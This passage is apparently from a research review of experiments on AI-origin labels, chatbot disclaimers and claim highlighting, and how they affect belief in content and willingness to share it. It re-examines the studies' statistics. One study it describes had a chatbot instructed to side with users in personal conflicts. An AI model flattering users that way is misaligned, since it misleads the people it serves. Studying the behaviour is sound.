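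These banners differ in several ways at once, so the second experiment used labels made from interchangeable parts. A label could include a statement that the image was "edited or digitally altered" or "generated using artificial intelligence", a warning that it "could mislead people", or both a statement and the warning. The experiment compared five labels with an unlabelled control. Two labels had only a statement about how the image was made, one had only the harm warning, and two had both.

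Participants first rated how likely they were to share the post, like it, comment on it and look for more information about it, each on a five-point scale. They then answered unrelated questions, such as ones about their emotions or values, to take their minds off the post. After that, they rated how much they believed the post's claim. This order avoids the problem in the test of Facebook's "Disputed" tag, where the accuracy question came first.

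### Belief fell more than sharing

Every kind of label lowered belief, and on average the labels also lowered willingness to share. The table gives effects in standard deviations, with 95% intervals for sharing where Wittenberg and colleagues report them. Asterisks mark values calculated from the published averages, assuming the groups were about equal in size.

| | Belief | Sharing intention |
|---|---|---|
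| **First experiment** | | |
| All four labels | −0.21 | −0.15 (−0.24 to −0.07) |
| AI-Generated | −0.14 | −0.04 (−0.15 to 0.08) |
| Average of the other three | −0.23* | −0.19* |
| **Second experiment** | | |
| All five labels | −0.25 | −0.11 (−0.20 to −0.03) |
| AI-Generated | −0.23* | −0.07 (−0.18 to 0.04) |
| Altered | −0.17* | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.01) |
| Average of the three "could mislead" labels | −0.28* | −0.13* |

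In the first experiment, the Artificial, Manipulated and False labels each significantly reduced sharing intention, but the AI-Generated label did not. The Manipulated label reduced belief the most, by 0.27 SD, compared with 0.23 SD for the False label.

In the second experiment, the two combined labels reduced belief the most. The AI-Generated label with "could mislead people" added reduced it by 0.34 SD, and the Altered label with the same addition reduced it by 0.28 SD. These combined effects were, if anything, slightly smaller than the sum of the separate ones, perhaps because either message alone is enough to make most people suspicious.

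People treated the AI-origin label as evidence about whether content was true, although it only indicates how the content was made. In the second experiment, they rated the AI-Generated label as more helpful than the plain "could mislead" label for judging whether the content was true. Their suspicion was justified because every image was misleading, but the experiments cannot show how the same label would affect an accurate AI illustration or AI art.

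### Do AI labels fail to deter sharing?

Later papers tend to report that the AI-Generated label had little or no effect. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026), for example, cites the experiments as showing that AI-origin labels alone had little effect on people's intentions to engage with posts. That is a fair description of the estimates, but they don't establish that AI labels fail to deter sharing.

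The intervals are too wide for that conclusion. In the first experiment, the interval for the AI-Generated label extends to −0.15 SD, which is the average effect of all four labels. In the second, it extends to −0.18, beyond the average of −0.11. The results of each experiment are therefore compatible with an AI label that reduces sharing as much as the average label, has no effect, or slightly increases sharing.

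Pooling the two estimates narrows the range. Wittenberg and colleagues do not report a pooled estimate for this label, so the following calculation is only a rough guide. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard errors are 0.23 / 3.92 ≈ 0.059 and 0.22 / 3.92 ≈ 0.056. Weighting each estimate by its precision gives the second slightly more influence:

0.48 × (−0.04) + 0.52 × (−0.07) ≈ −0.06 SD.

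The pooled standard error is about 0.041, so the interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.02 SD. This interval accounts for chance differences in who took part but not for the choice of images, and the two experiments had 14 images in common.

The best guess is a small reduction in sharing intention, of 0.06 SD. If answers have a standard deviation of 1.25 points, as in the earlier hypothetical experiment, that is about 0.07 points on a five-point scale, the same as if seven people in every hundred moved down one step and the rest did not change. An experiment of the same kind would need about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small, but the groups in these experiments had roughly 650 to 730.

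### Comparing one label with another

To show that two labels differ in effect, researchers have to estimate the difference between them and put an interval around it. The False label significantly reduced sharing and the AI-Generated label didn't, but that doesn't show that the False label works better. Suppose one label has an effect of −0.12 SD, with an interval from −0.23 to −0.01, and another has an effect of −0.10 SD, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.01. Only the first effect is statistically significant, but the two differ by just 0.02 SD, which chance alone could easily produce.

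Wittenberg and colleagues found that the Manipulated label reduced belief by 0.13 SD more than the AI-Generated label did, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.24. The False label reduced belief by 0.09 SD more than the AI-Generated label did, but the interval for that difference includes zero.

The averages in the table allow a similar comparison for sharing. In the first experiment, the other three labels reduced sharing intention by about 0.15 SD more than the AI-Generated label did (rough interval 0.05 to 0.24), which is decent evidence of a real difference. In the second experiment, the three labels with a harm warning reduced it by only about 0.06 SD more (rough interval −0.03 to 0.15).

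A plain AI-origin label probably deters sharing less than a label that casts doubt on the content, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The gap in the first experiment also doesn't come only from warnings of harm, because the Artificial label described only how the content was made and still reduced sharing intention significantly. The Altered label in the second experiment used nearly the same words, but its effect was not significant. One of these two results is probably misleading, or the word "artificial" itself discourages sharing.

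### Why sharing might change less than belief

Even if the AI-Generated label had deterred sharing purely by making people doubt the post, its effect on sharing should have been small. In Horne's experiment with labelled posts, the correlation between trust and willingness to share was only about 0.3. If that figure applied here and was entirely due to belief influencing sharing, a drop in belief of 0.14 SD would reduce sharing intention by 0.14 × 0.3 ≈ 0.04 SD. A drop of 0.23 SD would reduce it by about 0.07 SD. These happen to be the two estimates for the AI-Generated label.

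The same calculation predicts a reduction of about 0.07 SD for the other three labels in the first experiment, far less than the observed 0.19 SD. People may have had a further reason not to share images with these labels. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) suggests that sharing something marked as harmful could hurt people's social standing more than sharing something marked as AI-made. Someone who shares an image labelled "AI-Generated" can still claim to have found it funny or well made, but would find it harder to excuse sharing one labelled "Manipulated". This explanation fits the results, but the experiments did not measure what people expected their friends to think, and the correlation of 0.3 comes from a different set of posts.

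Inattention could also have hidden part of the effect. Some participants commented that they hadn't noticed the banner at first, and it would be easier to miss in a busy feed. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a photograph or a matching AI image, and with or without a credit or an AI label. Demand for the outlet's newsletter hardly changed, and people were poor at remembering where the picture had come from. A label can't affect subscribing or sharing if people don't take it in, although subscribing to a newsletter is very different from sharing a post.

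However, inattention cannot easily explain why the AI-Generated label did worse than the others, because all the banners had the same format and position. The AI-Generated label also lowered belief, so many people must have read it.

### Other experiments that measured sharing

*Labeling Synthetic Content* (Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) tested ten label designs on 911 people in August 2024. The designs included a red "Deepfake" warning across the picture, a discreet "Made with AI" label and a detailed list of edits. Participants rated eight images, half political and half about entertainment. The labels strengthened participants' belief that the images were AI-generated, by more than 0.4 SD for the two most effective designs, which both read "Made with AI". But the labels had no significant effect on liking, commenting or sharing.

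Average willingness to share was slightly higher with a label than without one (2.11 compared with 2.04 on a five-point scale). With a label, it was a little lower for political images (2.18 compared with 2.23) and higher for entertainment images (2.04 compared with 1.85), but neither difference was significant.

Gamage and colleagues' result is weaker evidence of no effect than it appears. They compared 6,611 ratings of labelled images with 648 ratings of unlabelled ones, but those 648 came from only about 81 people, who rated eight images each. Someone who rarely shares anything will give eight low ratings, which provide much less information than ratings from eight different people. The estimated effect is +0.05 SD, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.13 if every rating is independent. If one person's ratings correlate at 0.5, which is an assumption, the interval widens to about −0.12 to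 0.22 and includes the pooled estimate of −0.06 SD from the other two experiments.

Two features of the design would also have weakened any deterrent effect. Four of the eight images were real, but the treatment groups saw AI labels on those too, so the average includes the effect of wrong labels. Some participants recognised the real photographs and may have trusted the labels less. The questionnaire also lists the question about whether AI had created or altered the image before the one about sharing. If participants answered in that order, the control group was already thinking about AI when it decided what to share.

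Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, tested whether more detailed labels have a greater effect. Their 105 participants, nearly all undergraduates, saw AI images with one of three labels. The shortest read "AI-generated", a longer one also described the image and named the AI model, and the longest added that the image might not accurately represent real events. The longest label is similar to the combined labels in the second American experiment, yet sharing intention hardly varied between the three labels. The published statistics suggest that the averages were within a tenth of a point of each other on a five-point scale. Participants found the longest label clearer and more informative. Because every AI image had a label, the study could not test whether labels deter sharing compared with no label.

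Research on video is consistent with the American experiments. *How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust*, a 2026 study, varied the AI label and the quality of AI-generated videos. The label made the videos seem less authentic but did not directly change how willing people were to share them.

*Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a paper on how platforms label AI content, cites two studies from the same year in which engagement declined for AI-labelled content. Engagement usually includes likes and comments as well as shares, so it could decline without much change in sharing. Still, these findings are another reason not to treat the null results as settled.

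### What happens to images without a label

Labelling some AI images might make the unlabelled ones look real. This "implied authenticity effect" is the counterpart to the implied truth effect of fact-check labels. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested it in April 2025 on 877 Instagram users in Germany. Each person saw 12 Instagram-style posts, mostly about politics. Six had authentic photographs of real events, and six had images made or altered with AI, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring.

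The control group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images, chosen at random, carried either an "AI-generated" label or a "Misleading" one. For each post, participants judged whether the event shown had really happened.

Both labels made the labelled images seem less authentic, by 0.27 SD for "AI-generated" and 0.28 SD for "Misleading". These similar effects are weak evidence about how AI-origin labels compare with harm labels, because the text under "Misleading" also stated that the post contained AI-generated media. Adding a warning to the AI disclosure made no detectable difference to belief in this experiment.

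People who had seen labels rated unlabeled images 0.057 SD more authentic (interval 0.014 to 0.100). This increase was about a fifth the size of the labels' direct effect, compared with about a third in the first implied truth experiment.

Whether this is harmful depends on which images gained. Greater trust in authentic photographs is a benefit, and they made up two thirds of the unlabelled images in the labelled groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, authentic photographs gained 0.024, which was statistically significant, while unlabelled AI images gained 0.011, which was not. This does not establish that the gains differed, and when Pawelczyk and colleagues compared them directly, the gap could easily have been due to chance. It therefore remains unclear whether labels made people somewhat more willing to believe unlabelled AI images.

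A rough calculation suggests that labels would reduce average belief in AI images if they covered more than about 17% of them. On the same scale, a label lowered perceived authenticity by 0.091, and seeing labels raised it by 0.019 for unlabelled images overall. The calculation assumes that unlabelled AI images gain the full 0.019 and that neither effect changes with coverage. An audit that LeeYouk describes found platform labels on only 33% of the deepfakes that experts had identified in its sample. That is above 17%, though not by a wide margin, and users who think platforms label nearly everything might trust unlabelled images more than these participants did.

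Labelling more AI images would not protect people from real photographs with false captions. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 24 posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. The posts paired both true and false claims with both AI-generated and human-made images. One group saw no labels, one saw every AI image labelled, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong.

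People correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims with AI images when the images were labeled and 82.1% when they weren't. But people who saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims with AI images and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, apparently because they treated the label as a sign of whether the claim was true. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, averaging 0.41 with labels and 0.47 without on a standard measure of that ability, where zero means guessing.

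The experiment used equal numbers of all four kinds of post, so the balance would be different in a feed with fewer true AI-illustrated posts or fewer miscaptioned photographs. Its results still show why testing only misleading AI images can make AI-origin labels look more useful than they are, since every reduction in belief in those images is an improvement.

Neither experiment asked about sharing, and the posts that Höltervennhoff and colleagues used had no share button. If sharing followed belief, AI-origin labels could lead people to share fewer accurate posts with AI illustrations and more miscaptioned photographs, which would reduce sharing discernment. If perceived authenticity and sharing intention had a correlation of 0.3, a gain of 0.057 SD in perceived authenticity would raise sharing intention by about 0.02 SD, too little for a survey of ordinary size to detect. But the red "FALSE"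 stamps raised willingness to share unlabelled false headlines by much more than that, so AI labels could also have a larger effect.

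## Labels on AI-written headlines and messages

Some experiments on text have put AI-origin labels on both true and false items and asked people whether they would share them. Two of the best-known studies of labelled text report different effects on sharing, but most of the difference disappears when their results are put on the same scale. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, report that the label made people less willing to believe and share headlines, whether true or false. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, found that an AI label on a policy argument had no significant effect on how persuasive or accurate people found it, or on their willingness to share it.

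### Headlines

In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, in the summer of 2023, nearly 2,000 Americans each saw 16 headlines laid out like Facebook posts. Half the headlines were true and half were false. Each story had one headline written by a human and one written by ChatGPT from the full article, and participants saw one or the other. Half the participants rated the headlines' accuracy, and the other half rated how likely they would be to share them, both on six-point scales.

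One group saw no labels. In another, every AI-written headline had the label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence". In two more groups, some AI-written headlines had no label or some human-written ones had an AI label by mistake. In the last group, every false headline was labelled as false.

On AI-written headlines, the AI label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.21 points and willingness to share by 0.12 points, though the effect on sharing was not statistically significant (interval −0.34 to +0.10). In a second experiment, in March 2024, about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain rated the accuracy of ten headlines and their willingness to share them. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.12 points and willingness to share by 0.10 points (interval −0.21 to +0.02).

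The claim that people were less willing to share labelled headlines comes from an analysis that combined their answers about accuracy and sharing. The combined effect was significant, but for AI-written headlines, the effect on sharing alone was not significant in either experiment.

The "false" label lowered willingness to share by 0.52 points, nearly as much as it lowered perceived accuracy (0.58), so sharing had room to fall much further than it did with the AI label. This is evidence against Altay and Gilardi's suggestion that sharing may have had little room to fall because most people didn't want to share the headlines anyway. Average willingness to share was 2.29 out of 6, and 6.7% of participants said they were extremely unlikely to share any of the headlines.

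The "false" label reduced willingness to share false AI-written headlines by 0.38 points more than the AI label did (interval 0.16 to 0.60), so people don't treat "AI-generated" as meaning "false". The experiments on images left this comparison uncertain.

Participants overestimated how much the AI label would affect them. About 60% thought it would make them less willing to share a headline, but average willingness fell by only about a tenth of a point.

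### Policy arguments

Gallegos and colleagues had 1,601 Americans each read one argument of about 100 words on a policy issue, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. They chose issues on which few people have firm views, so that the arguments could persuade people. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the arguments, and the researchers corrected the factual errors.

In the preprint by Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), some participants read that the argument came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", some read that it came from "a policy expert", and the rest were told only that it was "information". Participants also picked a number from 1 to 10 to choose which AI model or expert they would hear from, which made the label hard to overlook.

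The arguments raised support for the positions they defended by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this gain by only 0.11 points, with an interval from −1.73 to +1.96. Willingness to share averaged 43.9 with the AI label, 45.6 with no label and 45.7 with the human expert label.

Disbelief in the label is unlikely to explain the null result. Gallegos and colleagues report that 94.6% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, as did 89.3% of those who saw the human label. However, these figures appear to include people who hadn't wondered who wrote the text until the researchers asked. So although few people rejected the label, some may not have had it in mind while reading.

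### The same results on one scale

The two studies used different scales, so the table gives each effect as a percentage of the distance between the lowest and highest possible answers. All comparisons are with unlabelled text.

| Experiment | Perceived accuracy | Sharing intention |
|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi, 2023 | −4.2% (−6.6 to −1.6) | −2.4% (−6.8 to 2.0) |
| Altay and Gilardi, 2024 | −2.4% (−4.0 to −0.8) | −2.0% (−4.2 to 0.4) |
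| Gallegos and colleagues | −0.4% (−2.7 to 2.0) | −1.7% (−5.5 to 2.2) |

The three estimates for sharing are almost the same, and their average, weighted by precision, is a reduction of about 2.0% of the scale (interval 0.2% to 3.8%). The calculation is rough because it treats a six-point scale and a 101-point scale as equivalent, and the interval only just excludes zero, but it makes a small reduction in sharing intention more likely than none. Answers in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment had a standard deviation of about 32 points, so a 2-point drop would be about 0.06 SD. That is about half the average effect of all the labels that Wittenberg and colleagues tested on AI images (0.15 SD in one experiment and 0.11 SD in the other), but close to the rough pooled estimate for their plain "AI-Generated" label alone.

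The studies differ more on perceived accuracy. The gap between Gallegos and colleagues' result and that of Altay and Gilardi's first experiment is probably too large to be due to chance, but the gap with their second experiment could be.

### Why the label lowered belief in headlines

"AI-generated" can mean anything from a spelling check to an article that no human ever read. Altay and Gilardi's second experiment tested whether the meaning matters by giving three further groups a definition before they saw the labelled headlines:

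| Definition | What a journalist did | What AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Chose the topic and wrote the article | Improved its clarity and style |
| Medium | Chose the topic and provided sources | Wrote a first draft |
| Strong | Nothing mentioned | Chose the topic and wrote the whole article |

The label lowered combined ratings of accuracy and sharing by 0.08 points when it came with the strong definition, about the same as the 0.10 points with no definition. It had no significant effect with the weak or medium definition. People who get no explanation seem to assume that AI did everything. When Altay and Gilardi asked what the label meant, participants agreed most with "AI wrote the whole article".

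Perceived accuracy was 0.17 points lower with the strong definition than with the weak one. Willingness to share was 0.08 points lower, but that difference was not statistically significant, so the result is better evidence about belief than about sharing.

The assumption of full automation can't by itself explain why the studies differ, because Gallegos and colleagues also told participants that AI had generated the text. But it may matter more for news, because readers of a headline depend on a reporter having checked that the event happened. Readers can judge an argument for paying college athletes largely on its merits. The one Gallegos and colleagues used gave revenue figures and named its sources, whereas the headlines didn't show which outlet had published them. Gallegos and colleagues also described their AI as an expert, which may have offset any distrust.

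A British experiment suggests that the effect persists even when people have more to read. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 adults an article about universal basic income, designed to look like a BBC News page. Half saw a version that ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". The researchers drew participants from a panel recruited by randomly sampling addresses, so the results represent the British public better than those from volunteers on survey websites.

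The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or 4.1% of the scale, about as much as in the first headline experiment. It also made people slightly less interested in learning about the policy. But it had no detectable effect on support for basic income, and Gallegos and colleagues likewise found no detectable effect on support for the policies in their experiment. People can apparently trust a text a little less without changing their minds about what it argues for. Lower perceived accuracy might lead people to share less, but Wang and colleagues did not ask about sharing.

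Familiarity with AI may also affect how people respond to labels. Half of Wang and colleagues' participants read a short explanation of generative AI and its use in journalism before they read the article. The published estimates imply that the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.24 points among people who had not read the explanation and by about 0.08 among those who had. Gallegos and colleagues recruited from Prolific, a survey website whose users tend to know AI-written text well. But Altay and Gilardi also recruited there, and Gallegos and colleagues found no sign that experience with AI tools changed the label's effect on persuasion.

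The studies also differ in what people assumed about unlabelled text. Altay and Gilardi told everyone in their second experiment that any AI-generated headlines would be labelled. The control group therefore had reason to think that people had written everything they saw, so the experiment in effect compared "AI" with "human" headlines. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, 31% of those who saw no label thought that AI had written the argument, and another 30% weren't sure. These existing suspicions limited the effect a label could have.

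However, comparing an AI label with a human one doesn't always produce a larger effect on sharing. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, the difference in sharing between the AI label and the human expert label was no larger than between the AI label and no label. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Morosoli, van der Goot and colleagues (2025) showed 207 Dutch adults a headline credited either to AI or to a human journalist. The AI credit made the source seem less credible but had no overall effect on willingness to share. It reduced sharing intention for a headline about immigration but not for one about a donation to a museum. With one headline per topic and so few participants, this is only weak evidence that AI labels matter more for political news. Only about 44% of the people shown the AI credit correctly answered afterwards that the article was not written by a human, so many may have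 missed it.

### True and false posts in China

In two Chinese experiments on health and food posts, both from the spring of 2024, AI labels made people warier of true posts than of false ones. This makes the labels less useful against misinformation.

Li and Yang (2024), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy*, had 800 people read four items: a true and a false news story, and a true and a false advertisement. For half of them, every item carried a yellow warning sign and the words "Content generated by AI". The label had no significant effect on perceived accuracy, credibility or sharing intention overall. But its effect on sharing differed significantly between true and false items:

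| Willingness to share (1 to 7) | No label | AI label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True news | 5.39 | 5.23 | −0.17 |
| True advertisement | 4.74 | 4.54 | −0.20 |
| False news | 4.25 | 4.48 | +0.23 |
| False advertisement | 3.21 | 3.19 | −0.02 |

Sharing discernment, averaged over news and advertisements, fell from 1.34 points to 1.05. Li and Yang report that none of the four changes was individually significant, so it isn't clear that the label made false news more attractive. The result for true items is more believable because it resembles another of Altay and Gilardi's findings. When they wrongly put the AI label on human-written headlines, willingness to share fell by about 0.22 points on their six-point scale. Li and Yang's true items were also real posts by human authors, so the AI label on them was wrong.

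They also recruited everyone for the labelled group before recruiting anyone for the unlabelled group, so some of the differences between the groups could be due to different kinds of people signing up at different times.

The other experiment found a far larger effect, but it measured credibility rather than sharing. It showed 433 people eight science posts written by GPT-4 in the style of the social network Weibo, half of them true and half false. A random selection carried a red notice saying that the platform had detected AI-generated content. The notice lowered the credibility of true posts by 0.21 points on a five-point scale and, according to the published model, raised that of false posts by about 0.71. People found true posts clearly more credible than false ones without the notice, but about equally credible with it.

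One proposed explanation is that Chinese readers tend to see AI as objective, which makes a false claim that sounds factual more credible, while the lack of a human expert makes a true explanation less convincing. But an increase of 0.71 points doesn't fit the rest of the evidence. Li and Yang recruited through the same Chinese survey platform in the same months and also used health topics, yet the label changed the perceived accuracy of their false items by no more than 0.02 points on a seven-point scale. The larger result may depend on the particular posts or the wording of the notice, and it needs replication before anyone concludes that AI labels make misinformation more believable.

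### The cost of deterring accurate posts

Altay and Gilardi found that the AI label had similar effects on true and false headlines. This is less worrying than the Chinese results, but such a label reduces sharing without making people better at choosing true headlines over false ones to share, and it can stop many accurate posts from being shared.

Suppose a platform has 1,000 AI-written posts, of which 800 are accurate and 200 false, and 100 people see each one. Without labels, viewers share accurate posts 12% of the time and false ones 10% of the time. An AI label lowers both rates by one percentage point. Alternatively, fact-checkers could label 80 of the false posts, cutting shares of those posts by a quarter, which is about the reduction that Martel and Rand found in surveys. (All the other numbers are invented.)

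| | Shares of accurate posts | Shares of false posts |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 9,600 | 2,000 |
| AI label on all 1,000 posts | 8,800 | 1,800 |
| Fact-check label on 80 false posts | 9,600 | 1,800 |

Both policies prevent 200 shares of false posts, but the AI label also prevents 800 shares of accurate ones. With the AI label, discernment stays at two percentage points, and false posts still account for about 17% of all shares. As a way to limit misinformation, the label would be worthwhile only if a false share did more than four times as much harm as an accurate share did good.

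That might be true of a dangerous medical claim set against routine sports reports. The balance also depends on what people use AI to write. If 800 of the 1,000 posts were false, the same label would prevent 800 shares of false posts and 200 of accurate ones. But where platforms rely on uploaders to disclose AI use, the labelled posts may well be more accurate than AI-written posts overall, because people who set out to deceive have little reason to disclose it.

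Altay and Gilardi conclude that platforms should label false AI-written content as false, not just as AI-generated. They also recommend explaining what an AI label means, since people who learned that AI had only polished or drafted an article did not rate it lower. Such an explanation would protect accurate journalism, but it would also remove any deterrent effect the label had on false articles. A propagandist could also claim that a journalist wrote the article and AI only tidied the prose, and a platform would have trouble proving otherwise.

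## Warnings on chatbot answers

People also read AI-written text when they ask a chatbot a question, usually with a standing notice that the chatbot can make mistakes. Several research teams have tested whether such notices make people trust or follow the answers less, but very few have tested whether they make people less willing to share the answers.

### An experiment with a share button

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, measured both. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write correct, slightly false and very false answers to questions that people often get wrong, and showed the answers to 419 participants. One correct answer gave the Sun's true colour as white. The slightly false version changed this to pale violet, and the very false version changed it to neon green and added that space agencies had kept it secret. Some participants saw a notice modelled on ChatGPT's,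 which warned that responses "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Participants could press like, dislike or share before they rated an answer's accuracy.

The warning lowered the average accuracy rating from 3.29 to 3.13 for slightly false answers and from 2.56 to 2.30 for very false ones. It had no detectable effect on ratings of correct answers. Participants who saw it also pressed dislike more often, but the warning had no detectable effect on sharing (F = 0.07, p = 0.80).

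Every answer carried the same notice, so it probably worked by making participants check each answer against what they already knew. False answers are less likely to pass that check. The very false ones also contained giveaways, such as the secretive space agencies, and their ratings fell the most. Nahar and colleagues produced these errors on purpose with a model that is now several generations old. Current chatbots' accidental errors may be harder to spot, and if so, a reminder to be careful would help less.

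### How far sharing could have fallen

The null result on sharing is weaker evidence of no effect than its p-value of 0.80 suggests. With two groups, F is the square of the ratio of the estimated effect to its standard error, so the estimate was about 0.26 standard errors from zero. If the groups were about equal in size, the standard error was about √(1/210 + 1/210) ≈ 0.098 SD. The estimated effect was therefore an increase or a decrease of about 0.03 SD, with a 95% interval extending about 0.19 SD on each side. In either case, the interval includes a reduction of 0.16 SD, which is slightly more than the average effect of the labels that Wittenberg and colleagues tested on AI images.

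Participants shared only 11% to 15% of the answers, so sharing had little room to fall. If the warning had cut sharing by a quarter, as fact-check labels do in surveys, the rate would have dropped by only about three percentage points. If we assume that participants' sharing rates had a standard deviation of 20 points, 0.16 SD is also about three points, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect that large.

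A warning that worked only by lowering belief would have been harder still to detect. Without the warning, participants rated very false answers 0.73 points less accurate than slightly false ones. If the range of 11% to 15% covers every type of answer, the two types differed in sharing by at most four percentage points. At that rate, the 0.26-point drop in perceived accuracy for very false answers would reduce sharing by at most

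4 × 0.26 / 0.73 ≈ 1.4 percentage points.

The share button also didn't send the answer to anyone, and participants were reading answers to questions they hadn't asked. Someone who asks a chatbot about a child's rash may have a partner waiting to hear the answer. The experiment can't show whether a warning would affect sharing in that situation.

### Compared with a fact-check label

| | Fact-check label | General chatbot warning |
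|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The post is false, altered or misleading | None; errors are possible |
| Target | One post and near-identical copies | Every answer, right or wrong |
| Source | Fact-checkers outside the platform | The company that runs the chatbot |
| Timing | After a review, often once the post has spread | When the user first reads the answer |
| Audience | Anyone who sees the labelled post | The person using the chatbot |
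| Repetition | On the few posts that fact-checkers have rated | On every visit |

The biggest weakness of these warnings is probably that they don't single out the answers most likely to be wrong. If a chatbot gets 5% of its answers wrong and every answer carries the warning, an answer with the warning still has a 5% chance of being wrong. The warning can correct users who think chatbots never make mistakes, but users who already know the error rate learn nothing from it. If it made people 10% less likely to share each answer, right or wrong, it would stop them from sharing 19 correct answers for every wrong one.

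The warning has the advantage of appearing before anyone can share the answer. But people who share a post with a fact-check label know that later readers will see the label too. If such labels deter sharing partly because people worry about what their friends will think, a private chatbot warning can't deter sharing in that way.

It is also unclear how people interpret a warning from the product itself. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a small survey, quotes a respondent whose confidence rose because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits.

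### Newer tests of general warnings

*To Rely or Not to Rely* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports the most encouraging result for a general warning. In the study, 400 people answered two hard logic questions from a law school admission test, read advice written by GPT-4o, and answered again. Half the advice was wrong. For one group, all the advice ended with a reminder to verify it.

Among participants whose first answer differed from the advice, those who saw the reminder rejected wrong advice 56% of the time, compared with 44% in the control group. They accepted correct advice 71% of the time, compared with 66%. Neither change was clearly significant on its own, but the ratio of the acceptance rate for correct advice to the rate for wrong advice rose significantly, from 1.17 to 1.62. The reminder did not significantly improve this ratio when people estimated the number of chickpeas or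 jellybeans in a jar. The positive result comes from two questions and was one of several comparisons, so it could be partly luck.

Other experiments found less effect. Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues showed 508 people a chatbot's information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. A disclaimer about the chatbot's uncertain training data had no significant effect on how trustworthy or credible people found it, and their existing attitudes mattered more.

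*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings in live conversations. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side, while a banner stayed above the chat. The plain version, "This chatbot is AI, not human", had no detectable effect on any outcome measured. Two stronger versions warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and one of these added that this can harm relationships and well-being.

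The stronger warnings lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 SD but did not significantly affect whether people thought they had been in the right or whether they intended to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change what people think of a chatbot without changing its influence on them.

The evidence for that contrast is weaker than the title suggests. The stronger warnings lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 SD, only slightly less than they lowered one of the two measures of trust (0.11 SD). Before the experiment, the researchers had set 0.15 SD as the smallest effect that mattered. The intervals for the two estimates of belief extend to 0.19 and 0.20 SD, so they don't rule out an effect of that size, and the result is inconclusive. There is better evidence that the warnings don't help people repair relationships,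 at least for the longest version, whose interval excludes any improvement larger than 0.09 SD.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people that a chatbot was meant to persuade them made it less persuasive.

These experiments measured trust, persuasion and decisions, but none measured sharing. A person might follow bad advice but hesitate to send it to a friend, or send it without following it.

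### AI search summaries

Many people now read AI summaries at the top of a search page without opening a chatbot. In an experiment with 2,004 people, *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that these summaries moved readers' attitudes, policy support and behavioural intentions towards the position presented in the summary.

Making people more sceptical of summaries may not prevent this. Participants in *First Impressions* (2026) mostly said they trusted user reviews more than the AI summary. Yet the summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it as such. Such people already believe that AI can be wrong, so they would learn little from a warning about it.

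Notices that ask users to check the answer also depend on users checking it. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed a month of browsing by 900 Americans and found that they clicked a cited source in only about 1% of visits to Google's AI Overviews. The study measured real behaviour, but it missed people who checked an answer some other way, and the answers to most searches probably don't need checking.

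### Warnings on individual claims

A chatbot or search engine could instead mark the claims that look doubtful, which would make the warning more like a fact-check label. Li and Aral (2025) tested this in *Human Trust in AI Search* and, unusually, asked about sharing. In March and April 2024, 4,927 Americans each read nine answers from Google's AI Overviews on topics such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. They rated how willing they were to share each answer with an interested friend, on a scale from 1 to 7.

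One group saw orange highlighting on claims for which Google Search had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Some answers also had green highlighting on claims that Google had found support for. Li and Aral chose the highlighted passages by hand, so they tested the idea of highlighting rather than a working detector.

| Comparison | Change in willingness to share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
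| Highlighted answers and plain ones | −0.18 | −0.30 to −0.06 |
| Orange only and orange with green | −0.49 | −0.60 to −0.38 |
| Answers with and without source links | +0.12 | 0.00 to 0.24 |
| Explanation of AI search and no explanation | +0.01 | −0.11 to 0.13 |

(Li and Aral's published standard errors for the comparisons between groups treat one person's nine ratings as independent. The intervals for those comparisons are wider and come from their randomisation test, which avoids the problem.)

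Li and Aral report that both kinds of highlighting reduced willingness to share, but their averages suggest that orange-only answers account for nearly all of the fall. Highlighting changed willingness to share by −0.18 on average, and the two versions differed by 0.49. If half the highlighted answers were orange-only, the effect was about −0.42 for orange alone and +0.07 for orange with green. The mixed version could have reduced sharing much only if well under half of the highlighted answers were orange-only.

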